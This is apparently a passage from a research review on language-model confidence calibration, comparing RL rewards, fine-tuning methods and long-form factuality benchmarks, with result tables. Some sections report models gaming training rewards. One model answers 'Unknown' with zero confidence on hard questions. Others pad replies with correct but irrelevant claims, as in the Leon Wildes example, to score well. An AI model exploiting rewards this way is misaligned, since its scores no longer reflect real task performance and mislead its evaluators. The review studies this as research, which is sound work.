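| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
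| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

ECE and AUROC both improved on average for all three models, so the training did more than lower the models' stated confidence. But Qwen's ECE on GSM8K didn't change, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA stayed at 0.51. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 but its AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.74, so the main change there was in Llama's overall level of stated confidence.

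The training also carried over to confidence stated in words. When the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, the trained Llama model had an average AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the original.

In another experiment, they trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama has no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it must have been judging only the question and the answer. Such training may therefore partly teach a model a general sense of which questions are hard and which answers look doubtful, rather than how to report its own uncertainty better.

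### Rewards that favour wrong answers

The RLCR reward is closer to failure than it looks. If the Brier penalty has a weight k, an honest report earns

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

on average. For k up to 1, this rises with p all the way from zero. For k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model that has less than a 50% chance of being right would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight that avoids this. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one makes the problem worse, since deliberate errors then pay whenever p is below about 65%.

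*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models exploit such rewards in practice. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of Qwen2.5 3B after training with each reward. The first three columns cover the hardest questions in each dataset. "Gaps" means the researchers removed two paragraphs at random.

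| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with gaps | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 32 | 42 | 21 | 66 |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 31 | 40 | 20 | 65 |
| Brier penalty doubled (k = 2) | 32 | 0 | 10 | 65 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 27 | 0 | 2 | 65 |

On DeepMath, both faulty rewards destroyed the model's accuracy. On HotpotQA with gaps, the doubled penalty halved accuracy on hard questions but lowered it by only about a sixth on easy ones. The formula predicts this pattern for a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

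On BigMath, however, the doubled penalty did no harm, even though the model was right on only a third of the hard questions. Damani and colleagues similarly found that the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy to zero on an artificial task of predicting random draws, but lowered it by less than three points on HotpotQA. A faulty incentive doesn't always produce the faulty behaviour, so success on one dataset doesn't show that a reward is safe on another.

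Even among rewards without this flaw, the choice of reward affects average confidence. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the opposite. The best policy is the same under all of them, but the trained models mostly leaned towards whichever error was penalised less. The paper measures this as accuracy minus average confidence, which describes only the overall level of confidence relative to accuracy and can't show whether any of these rewards improves discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

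### Confidence values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per mathematics question from three open models before any training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

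They show that training pushes each confidence value by an amount equal to its current probability times the difference between its score and the average score. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand replies, training will barely raise that rate, even on questions where 30% would be ideal. The same formula applies to ConfTuner's loss, although that method doesn't depend on the model writing "30%" by chance. The formula may also explain why some faulty rewards do no damage. Under those rewards, a model gains from deliberate errors only if it states a confidence near zero, which it may hardly ever do.

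After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, it still mostly stated a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. They conclude from the training curves that RLCR improved ECE but not discrimination. However, their final results show better discrimination on mathematics, with an average AUROC of 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 for the original model and 0.73 after training with right-or-wrong rewards. On eight tests of other subjects, including TriviaQA and PopQA, the gain was smaller, from 0.66 to 0.69.

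Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning, using an equal number of examples at each level of confidence. The target confidence for each reply is halfway between the model's success rate on that question over 50 attempts and the result of that reply (1 or 0). On the other subjects, adding this stage lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.31 to 0.18 and raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71. Fine-tuning alone cut the original model's ECE on those subjects from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the stated confidences became lower and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

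Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found the same clustering when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code. They also calculated confidence by averaging the possible values, weighted by the probabilities of the digits, instead of taking the value the model wrote.

| Training on mathematics | AUROC, written confidence | AUROC, digit probabilities |
|---|---|---|
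| None | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| RLCR | 0.83 | 0.85 |

When read this way, the model trained only to be right ranked its answers about as well as the one trained with RLCR. The information was already in the model, and RLCR mainly got more of it into the text. This is good evidence against a fixed limit, at least for mathematics. But accuracy was slightly lower with RLCR here (68% against 71%), a drop that Damani and colleagues had not found on HotpotQA.

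Fan and colleagues train the model to express confidence through the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a written number. This gave better calibration than RLCR on mathematics, and hundreds of usable cut-offs instead of about 15. Users would see that confidence only if the developer chose to display it.

### A training set without doubt

A badly chosen training set can make stated confidence worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan was to train it only on questions where its most frequent answer was correct.

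AUROC on new TriviaQA questions fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Almost every remaining example had a target near 95%, so the model learned to write "95%" whatever the question.

In a follow-up outside the registered plan, the researcher put the removed questions back. AUROC rose to 0.77, above the 0.70 of a measure based on the model's output probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.50, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. Accuracy fell to 50%, as it had with the filter in place, so learning from false answers can't be the whole reason for the drop.

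The rescued model almost always gave its confidence as "5%" or "95%". Its answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, and those at 95% were right 77% of the time. Its stated confidence had become much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the values were still far too extreme. Relabelling them as 22% and 77% would largely correct this. On MMLU, which it had not been trained on, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

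## Why a single-fact answer is a special case

Someone curious about Michio Sugeno is more likely to ask for a short biography than to ask who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award. The biography might make twenty claims about dates, posts, inventions and prizes. Wei and colleagues, who built SimpleQA, left open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long replies. There are seven reasons to doubt that results on confidence and abstention carry over to long replies, and one good argument that they do.

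### One number for twenty claims

Suppose each of the 20 claims has a 90% chance of being true. On average two will be false, however the errors are related. The chance that the biography contains no errors at all is another matter. If the claims are independent, it is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If the claims are either all true or all false, perhaps because the model is describing either the right person or a namesake throughout, the probability that every claim is true is 0.90. A reader who sees "I am 90% sure" at the end of the biography can't tell what the 90% refers to.

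Real errors seem closer to independent, at least within one reply. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, marked each claim in GPT-4o's biographies as supported or not. Errors in neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and the correlation was near zero for claims further apart. But this calculation compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it can't detect that some biographies are much worse than others. If claims are 99% reliable in half the biographies and 81% reliable in the rest, the average is still 90%, but the chance of an error-free biography is

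$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.99^{20}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.81^{20}) \approx 0.42$$

One number can still work if everyone agrees what it refers to. The expected share of true claims is 90% in all three cases, so a tester could ask for that share and compare it with the actual share. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, extend ECE in this way to any numerical measure of how good a reply is. The expected share suits a reader who wants a single date from the biography, but an editor who plans to print the whole biography needs to know the probability that every claim is true, which depends on how the errors cluster.

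### The writer picks the claims

In a test, the examiner chooses the question and a marker records when the model declines to answer, but a model writing a biography can leave out facts it is less sure of without anyone recording a refusal. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of being right about each of ten facts and a 70% chance for each of ten others. If it writes all twenty, its expected precision (the share of its claims that are true) is 84.5%. If it writes only the first ten, its expected precision is 99%, even though it knows exactly as much.

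GPT-4o seems to use its more reliable facts first. Zhao and colleagues found that its precision was 94.5% in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. To find out why, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each topic had its own 400-word reply and 88.3% when both topics shared a 400-word reply. The model was apparently running out of reliable facts. It may put reliable facts first because it assesses its own confidence, or because well-documented facts come first in most writing about a person.

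Models can learn to exploit this freedom during training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding precision alone led to much shorter replies, since a reply with one true fact scores as well as a reply with fifty. When detail was rewarded too, a model could still score well by adding correct but irrelevant facts. In one early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

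Chen and colleagues added a reward for relevance and overall quality. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues reproduced the method with less training and still found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. Across all the tested methods that gave long answers, leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

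The obvious remedy is to measure recall too, the share of relevant facts that the reply includes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes its list of relevant facts from documents retrieved for the question. Such a list is rarely complete, so *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can derive every fact that an explanation of a pit stop should cover. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of the six general-purpose models (0.89), but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last when the score included recall. In English, it covered 84% and came first. The result shows that high precision can hide omissions. It does not show that models omit facts they doubt, because the prompt supplied the facts and Grok had no obvious reason to doubt the ones it left out.

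For most topics nobody can list every relevant fact, so testers often just set a number K of true claims that a good reply should contain. With S true claims out of T, precision is S/T and recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. While S is below K, their harmonic mean is

$$F = \frac{2S}{T + K}$$

This measure is SimpleQA's F-score with K in place of the number of questions. It penalises a model for saying too little, but like SimpleQA's F-score, it also rewards guessing. A model scoring 0.6 can raise its expected score by adding claims that are only 31% likely to be true.

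The penalty rule for short answers transfers better, because a model can apply the same threshold to each claim as it would to a question. The tester still has to exclude irrelevant claims. Otherwise, an answer made up of correct but irrelevant claims, like the lecture on immigration law, would score very well.

### Leaving out, hedging and being less exact

A model writing a biography has more options than answering or declining when it is unsure of a birth date. It can leave the date out, write "probably", or give only the year. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats the less exact answer as a soft form of abstention and presents a system that produces such answers.

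Their system samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that agree. Starting from the most common answer, it adds the groups closest in meaning, then writes a vaguer claim that covers them all. For the date of Brexit, if "2020" is the most common answer, it adds "2019" before "2016", even if "2016" is more common than "2019". They use questions with known answers to set how much of the sample the claim has to cover to reach a chosen accuracy.

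Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite claims in this way. When the required confidence was low, the model kept "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994". When it was higher, the model wrote that he was born in 1994. At the highest of the three levels, it wrote that his birthday was "not a typical or common birthdate", which is hard to get wrong but uninformative.

Scoring such answers requires a value for partial information, so L alone no longer determines the right decision. Suppose a model's exact date has a 40% chance of being right and its year an 85% chance, and a wrong answer loses one point. The exact date earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. If a correct year is worth half a point, the year earns 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.275, so the model should give the year. If a correct year is worth only a tenth of a point, the year earns −0.065, and the model should leave the date out.

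This limit comes more from how short-form answers are marked than from the questions being short. Jiang and colleagues ran their system on SimpleQA and found that accuracy rose as the answers became less exact, but they had to change the marking instructions so that a correct, vaguer answer would count. Short tests could therefore measure this skill if they gave credit for such answers. They would also need to take hedges into account. Adding "but I am not sure" to a wrong name makes no difference to its mark on SimpleQA, although in a biography those words could show the reader which of twenty claims to check.

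### Several right answers

Each SimpleQA question has one answer, but other questions have several. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for a painkiller that treats headaches. A model that knows the subject well may say "ibuprofen" on one attempt and "acetaminophen" on the next. If 12 of 20 replies are "ibuprofen", 6 are "acetaminophen" and 2 are wrong, the model is right 90% of the time, but only 30% of its replies agree with "acetaminophen".

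To measure the effect, they wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. A typical question asks for one person who received a given award between two years, and a wider range of years allows more answers without changing the wording. They tested nine models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent:

| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
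| Answer agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Token probability | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Verbalised confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rose by almost 14 points while every measure of confidence fell. Answer agreement went from slightly above accuracy to 26 points below it. Token probability fell much less, by under 7 points, and because it started far above accuracy, its average ended up closer to accuracy. A measure's average can therefore become better calibrated even when the measure moves in the wrong direction.

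The harm is clearer in how the measures rank answers. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.81 on questions with a single correct answer. This fell to 0.74 on a mixture of all four question types, because right answers to questions with many correct answers ranked below wrong answers to questions with only one. Answer agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Verbalised confidence fell least, from 0.58 to 0.56, but it was already close to the chance level of 0.5.

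The problem is worse for models that know more. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model had more correct answers to choose from.

To solve this, Wang and colleagues add up the token probabilities of the sampled answers instead of relying on one. This gave an AUROC of 0.77 on the mixture and didn't noticeably hurt performance on single-answer questions. It works only if the answers to which a model assigns high probability are mostly right. A model that splits its probability between two names for the winner of one award would also get a high total, although at least one name must be wrong.

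All of these replies were still short. In a biography, far more than six statements could acceptably come next, so a low probability for the one the model chose is very weak evidence of whether it is true.

### Many wordings of one answer

Token probability is also divided among different ways of saying the same thing, which already complicates short answers and matters more as replies get longer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead. Their measure, semantic entropy, builds on ordinary entropy, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out:

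$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three separate answers. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

A second model puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each implies the other, given the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on sentence-length answers, with ten samples per question. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings and 0.70 for P(True). Like answer agreement, semantic entropy misses errors that the answering model makes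 consistently.

Grouping by meaning gets harder as answers get longer. For a question about when a television service launched, Farquhar and colleagues' system put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, and so treated the model as uncertain. When answers are whole paragraphs, hardly any two imply each other. Wang and Holmes describe a model that is certain of its answer and can support it with many facts, but mentions different ones each time. Its semantic entropy would be as high as if it were completely uncertain of the answer.

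One proposal is to replace the test of whether two replies mean the same thing with a score for how well one would serve the reader if the other were correct. Two replies that both name Sugeno but support the answer differently would then count as nearly equivalent. Uncertainty is measured as how far the best available reply is expected to fall short, judged against the model's own range of replies. This handles the Sugeno example, but someone has to decide what matters for each task. A stated confidence is a single number, so it avoids the problem of grouping replies.

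### Errors that carry forward

A model answers each SimpleQA question separately, but when it writes a biography, it conditions every sentence on the ones before. If it has given the wrong birth year, a matching wrong age a few lines later may have a very high token probability. That probability measures how well the age fits the text so far, including its errors.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, looked for such effects in 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for five facts about one topic. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. It was also higher after a run of right answers (57% after four) and lower after a run of wrong ones (24% after three).

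These patterns don't show that one error causes the next. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed, so a run of right answers is also a sign of an easy topic. The later questions may also have been harder.

Zhao and colleagues tested the causal claim by planting errors. They took the first sentence of a GPT-4o biography, changed a fact in it (for example, Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943), and had the model continue. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97% to 83%, as intended. Precision in the second sentence fell by only half a point, and across all the text after the first sentence it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. The length of the preceding text also made almost no difference.

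This is good evidence that ordinary slips don't make the rest of a biography less accurate. It is weaker evidence about errors that later claims depend on. Few facts about an actor's career follow from his exact birthday, but if a model begins with the wrong profession, or the wrong step in an argument, many more of its later claims can be wrong as a result.

### Claims without an agreed answer

A biography may also call Sugeno one of the most influential engineers of his generation. A model could attach "70%" to that claim, but it is unclear what would make it true or false, so neither a Brier score nor a calibration error is defined for it.

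Researchers mostly avoid such claims. Zhao and colleagues chose biographies and descriptions of things partly because they contain few debatable statements, and Wang, Ni and colleagues excluded subjects where the answer depends on opinion. Amatya and colleagues score long replies with VeriScore, a tool that extracts only verifiable claims. This is reasonable for measuring factual errors, but the score omits part of the reply, which could be the advice or judgement the user wanted.

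A tester can sometimes turn a judgement into a question with a checkable answer, such as whether most of a panel of engineers would call Sugeno influential. A stated confidence of 70% then has a clear meaning, but it is now a forecast of what the panel would say.

### Splitting a long reply into short questions

The case for short-form tests is that a long reply consists largely of single facts. If a program can split a biography into claims and turn each one into a question, a model that can accurately rate its confidence in short answers should be able to do the same for each claim in a biography it has written. The skill measured by short-form tests would then be part of what long replies require.

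Farquhar and colleagues built such a system for GPT-4. They extracted 150 claims from biographies of 21 people, and a model wrote questions that each claim might have answered. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. They measured a claim's uncertainty by how much these answers and the original claim differed in meaning. When they had simply regenerated sentences, one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. Asking fixed questions solved this problem, and the resulting scores helped identify false claims.

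For this to work in general, each claim has to make sense on its own. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film it refers to. The new question also mustn't presuppose the error it is meant to detect. If a biography wrongly credits someone with a prize, the question "In what year did she win it?" may get the same year every time, and the model will then appear certain about the invented prize.

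The model must also draw on the same knowledge in both settings. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked for the same facts singly and five at a time, and the two answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of facts. That is well above chance, since a model that was right on, for example, 40% of single questions and 35% of combined ones would match on 53% of facts if the two were unrelated. But about a quarter of the facts were right in one setting and wrong in the other, and many of the matches were facts the model got wrong both times. Perfectly calibrated confidence in the short answer could therefore still be a poor guide to whether the sentence in the biography is correct.

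Confidence has to carry over as well as correctness, and it depends on how the claim is presented to the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models gave some wrong multiple-choice answers almost no confidence when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's own. Confidence in a claim taken from a biography could likewise depend on whether the program presents the claim as the user's or the model's.

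Even accurate ratings for every claim wouldn't show which facts are missing or how errors cluster. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also argues that a flat list of separate checks can't represent order or grouping. For example, a set of instructions can be useless because its steps are in the wrong order, even if each step is correct.

Finally, a program could use the ratings to delete every claim below a threshold, as it can withhold short answers, but later sentences may depend on a deleted one, such as the sentence that named the film. A model that used its confidence while writing could avoid this by choosing a different claim or giving a less precise date. A test made up of separate questions gives it no chance to do this.

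## Experiments on confidence in long-form text

Most experiments on long replies treat each claim in the reply as a short answer. This lets researchers reuse the scores designed for single-fact questions, but they first have to split the reply into claims and decide which are true.

### From a reply to a set of scored claims

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes the usual method. For example, a model might write that *V for Vendetta* is a 132-minute film in English with production design by Owen Paterson.

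1. A second model splits the sentence into claims that each make sense alone: the film lasts 132 minutes, its original language is English, and Owen Paterson was its production designer.
2. A checking model compares each claim with a source, such as a Wikipedia page or search results, and marks it as supported or not.
3. The tester attaches a confidence to each claim. The first model can rate the claim from 0 to 10, or the tester can read P(True). The tester can also have the model write more replies to the same request and count how many support the claim.
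4. The tester pools the claims from all the replies and calculates ECE, the Brier score and AUROC as for short answers.

The splitting is partly arbitrary. One program might count the film's length and language as one claim and another might count them as two, which changes how much the sentence counts in the average. Splitting can also remove the context that made a claim true.

Checking the claims is a bigger problem. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduates mark about 120 claims from replies to research questions. They agreed on 92.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. The automatic judge matched their consensus on 87.9%, and an older, widely used checker matched it on 81.8%. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) reread 20 claims that Claude Sonnet 5 had marked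 as contradicted by Wikipedia, and overturned 15 of those verdicts.

The checker's mistakes matter most when nearly all the claims are true. Suppose 90% of claims are true and the checker gets 5% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones wrong. It will mark 14% of all claims as false, and about a third of those will actually be true. A model that gave every true claim the same high confidence and every false claim the same low one would have an AUROC of only 0.84, although it had separated them perfectly. If the checker and the model share misconceptions, marking errors can instead make the model's confidence look better than it is.

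### The same facts in short and long form

In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided much of the splitting problem by deciding in advance which facts a reply should contain. They took 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose several facts about each. In one long-form prompt, they asked for a paragraph on *V for Vendetta* that includes its length, language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. They also asked for the same facts one at a time in separate short questions. There are about 4,000 long prompts and more than 20,000 short questions.

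Both prompts instruct the model to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of. GPT-4o then marks each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain, where "uncertain" covers any hedge or admission of ignorance. The benchmark measures whether models hedge on the right facts. It doesn't collect confidence as a percentage, so it can't be used to calculate ECE or AUROC.

To find out which facts a model knows, the researchers asked it each short question five times at temperature 1. They counted a fact as unknown if all five answers were wrong. This is a generous definition of knowledge, since a fact counts as known if just one of the five answers is right, even by luck.

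None of the ten models tested, which included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of its unknown facts in either short answers or paragraphs. Eight of the ten expressed uncertainty more often in short answers, but GPT-4 did so more often in paragraphs (6.0%, compared with 3.1% in short answers). Rates this low are hard to compare because GPT-4o, which marked the responses, was wrong on 3% of short answers and 5% of long ones in a manual check.

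The difference in accuracy was clearer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated a fact without hedging, it was right 87% of the time in short answers and 75% of the time in paragraphs. Nine of the ten models were less accurate in paragraphs than in short answers, and most of them expressed no more doubt in paragraphs.

### How often the two forms agree

Yang and colleagues also sorted the facts by whether the model sounded certain or uncertain in short answers and in long text. Where the two differed, untrained Mistral 7B mostly hedged on a fact when asked about it alone and asserted it in a paragraph. The paper's main text describes the reverse, with many facts certain in short answers but uncertain in paragraphs. However, the main text and the figure caption give opposite orders for the letters in the mixed labels, U-C and C-U. The caption, which puts the short form first, must be right, because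 U-C is usually the larger group and an appendix reports more hedging in short answers (14.5% of facts for Mistral) than in long text (around 1%).

Before any training, Llama 3 8B expressed the same level of certainty in both forms for 91.9% of facts, and Mistral for 84.7%. These figures sound high, but nearly all the matches are facts that the model stated flatly both times. Mistral was uncertain about 14.5% of facts in short answers, about 1.2% in paragraphs, and about only 0.2% in both. If its hedges in the two forms had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

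$$0.145 \times 0.012 \approx 0.0017$$

which also rounds to 0.2%. Hedging on a fact in a short answer therefore gave almost no indication of whether Mistral would hedge on it in a paragraph.

### Training on short answers alone

The researchers then trained both models to express uncertainty, using examples of short answers, long answers or a mixture. The amount of training data was the same in each case. All figures are percentages.

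| Model and training | Unknown facts hedged, short | Unknown facts hedged, long | Known facts right, short | Known facts right, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 2.4 | 1.1 | 89.2 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, short answers | 38.6 | 13.4 | 79.5 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, long answers | 71.3 | 40.7 | 61.0 | 57.6 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 3.5 | 2.2 | 89.7 | 78.9 |
| Mistral 7B, short answers | 45.8 | 10.8 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
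| Mistral 7B, long answers | 58.1 | 37.8 | 62.7 | 62.2 |

After training on short answers, both models hedged on a large share of their unknown facts when asked one question at a time, but on far fewer when writing paragraphs. Training on long answers increased hedging in both formats.

Yang and colleagues report a sharp difference between the two models after short-answer training. In their figure, Llama 3 expressed uncertainty about 43.5% of all facts in long text, while Mistral did so for 0.6%. But the table above, combined with their other results for the same models, implies rates of roughly 11% for Llama 3 and 9% or 10% for Mistral. Yang and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. Some of Llama 3's hedging carried over to long text according to both sets of numbers, but only the figure supports the finding that almost none of Mistral's did.

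The advantage of long-answer training may also come more from subject matter than from length. The short training examples came from TriviaQA, while many of the long ones were descriptions of people and things, which is the kind of text UNCLE tests. Training on short and long versions of the same questions would be a fairer test.

More hedging also had drawbacks. After long-answer training, Llama 3's paragraphs correctly stated 57.6% of the facts it knew, down from 81.6%. The facts it stated without hedging were also correct less often (51.5%, down from 58.0%). Yang and colleagues combine both goals in one measure, the share of facts that a model either knew and stated correctly or didn't know and hedged on. By that measure, Llama 3's paragraphs barely improved, from 50.7% to 51.1%, while its short answers improved from 55.8% to 65.0%. Mistral's paragraphs improved from 46.9% to 52.0%.

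### Confidence claim by claim

Studies that attach a confidence score to each claim can test calibration and discrimination separately. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested both for open models on biographies, questions on 38 topics, and descriptions of things people had asked chatbots about. The averages below are calculated from its results for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on all three datasets.

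| Confidence in each claim | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| P(True), with added context | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Share of other replies that support the claim | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| The same, ignoring replies that don't mention it | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Agreement with the model's other replies was the best signal and stated ratings ranked claims less well, which matches what Xiong and colleagues found on short questions. The last row shows that much of the information came from omissions. A claim that the other replies leave out is more likely to be false, and a measure that ignores omissions misses this. Short questions don't provide this information, because every reply has to address the same fact.

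The paper also found worse calibration for single claims than for whole replies, but part of that difference arises because averaging over a reply cancels errors in opposite directions. Suppose a reply makes two claims, one true and one false, and the model gives each 50%. Each claim has a Brier score of 0.25. The reply as a whole has an average confidence of 50% and is 50% true, so its score is 0, the best possible. This cancellation doesn't help a reader who wants one fact from the reply.

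These models date from 2024 or earlier. Meyer and colleagues tested two newer ones, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, well above the 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. They then had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim, which gave an AUROC of 0.884.

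The apparent drop from short answers to biographies is modest, but only five of the 100 claims turned out to be false, so changing the confidence of one claim could change the result considerably. The researchers also reread only the claims that the checker had marked as contradicted, so they would have missed any false claims it had accepted. A list of five separate claims is also more like five short answers than a biography.

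Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) also split replies into claims in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, but the replies answered TriviaQA and TruthfulQA questions, so the study provides little evidence about long text. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.006 on TriviaQA, using agreement alone, and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, using stated confidence alone. Because the signals differ, the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of harder questions.

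The paper attributes the poor TruthfulQA result to false claims that GPT-4o stated confidently. However, it reports an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.002 for the same test, which would mean the checker marked almost no claims as wrong. The TriviaQA result is easier to interpret. The ECE of 0.006 is excellent, but the AUROC was only 0.62, so the confidence scores matched accuracy on average but were not very good at distinguishing false claims from true ones.

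### Long outputs with exact answers

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, used a program instead of a model to check outputs. Their benchmark, SALT, consists of tasks whose long outputs have exactly one correct form, such as multiplying two matrices or writing the complementary letters of a DNA sequence, so the program can mark every number or letter. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

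Measures based on token probabilities beat stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. The researchers also distinguish two ways of calculating AUROC. Pooling all the outputs rewards a model for being more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones. Comparing items only within a single output tests whether confidence can be used to find the errors in that output, which is what someone reading one biography needs. On the second measure, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was often little better than chance.

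Reasoning improved accuracy and ECE but lowered AUROC by an average of 23% compared with non-reasoning versions of the same models. ECE improved along with accuracy, and the researchers found no separate effect of reasoning on calibration.

SALT also found that earlier errors can lead to later ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues planted a wrong fact in the first sentence of biographies and found no loss of accuracy afterwards. When Amit and colleagues altered earlier letters in DNA outputs, the model became less likely to get the next letter right, although that letter doesn't depend on the earlier ones. The two results may both be correct, because Amit and colleagues changed many letters and Zhao and colleagues changed only one fact.

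None of this involves recalling facts, so it may not apply to biographies. The marking also goes by position, so if a model leaves out one DNA letter, every later letter moves up a place and will usually count as wrong, even though the model copied it correctly. Its confidence in those letters would then look misplaced.

Token probabilities do less well in studies of ordinary text. *IUQ* (2026) reports that methods based on token probabilities become less effective as text gets longer, and instead applies them to short answers about each claim. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, reports that these methods have an advantage on short answers but lose it on long ones.

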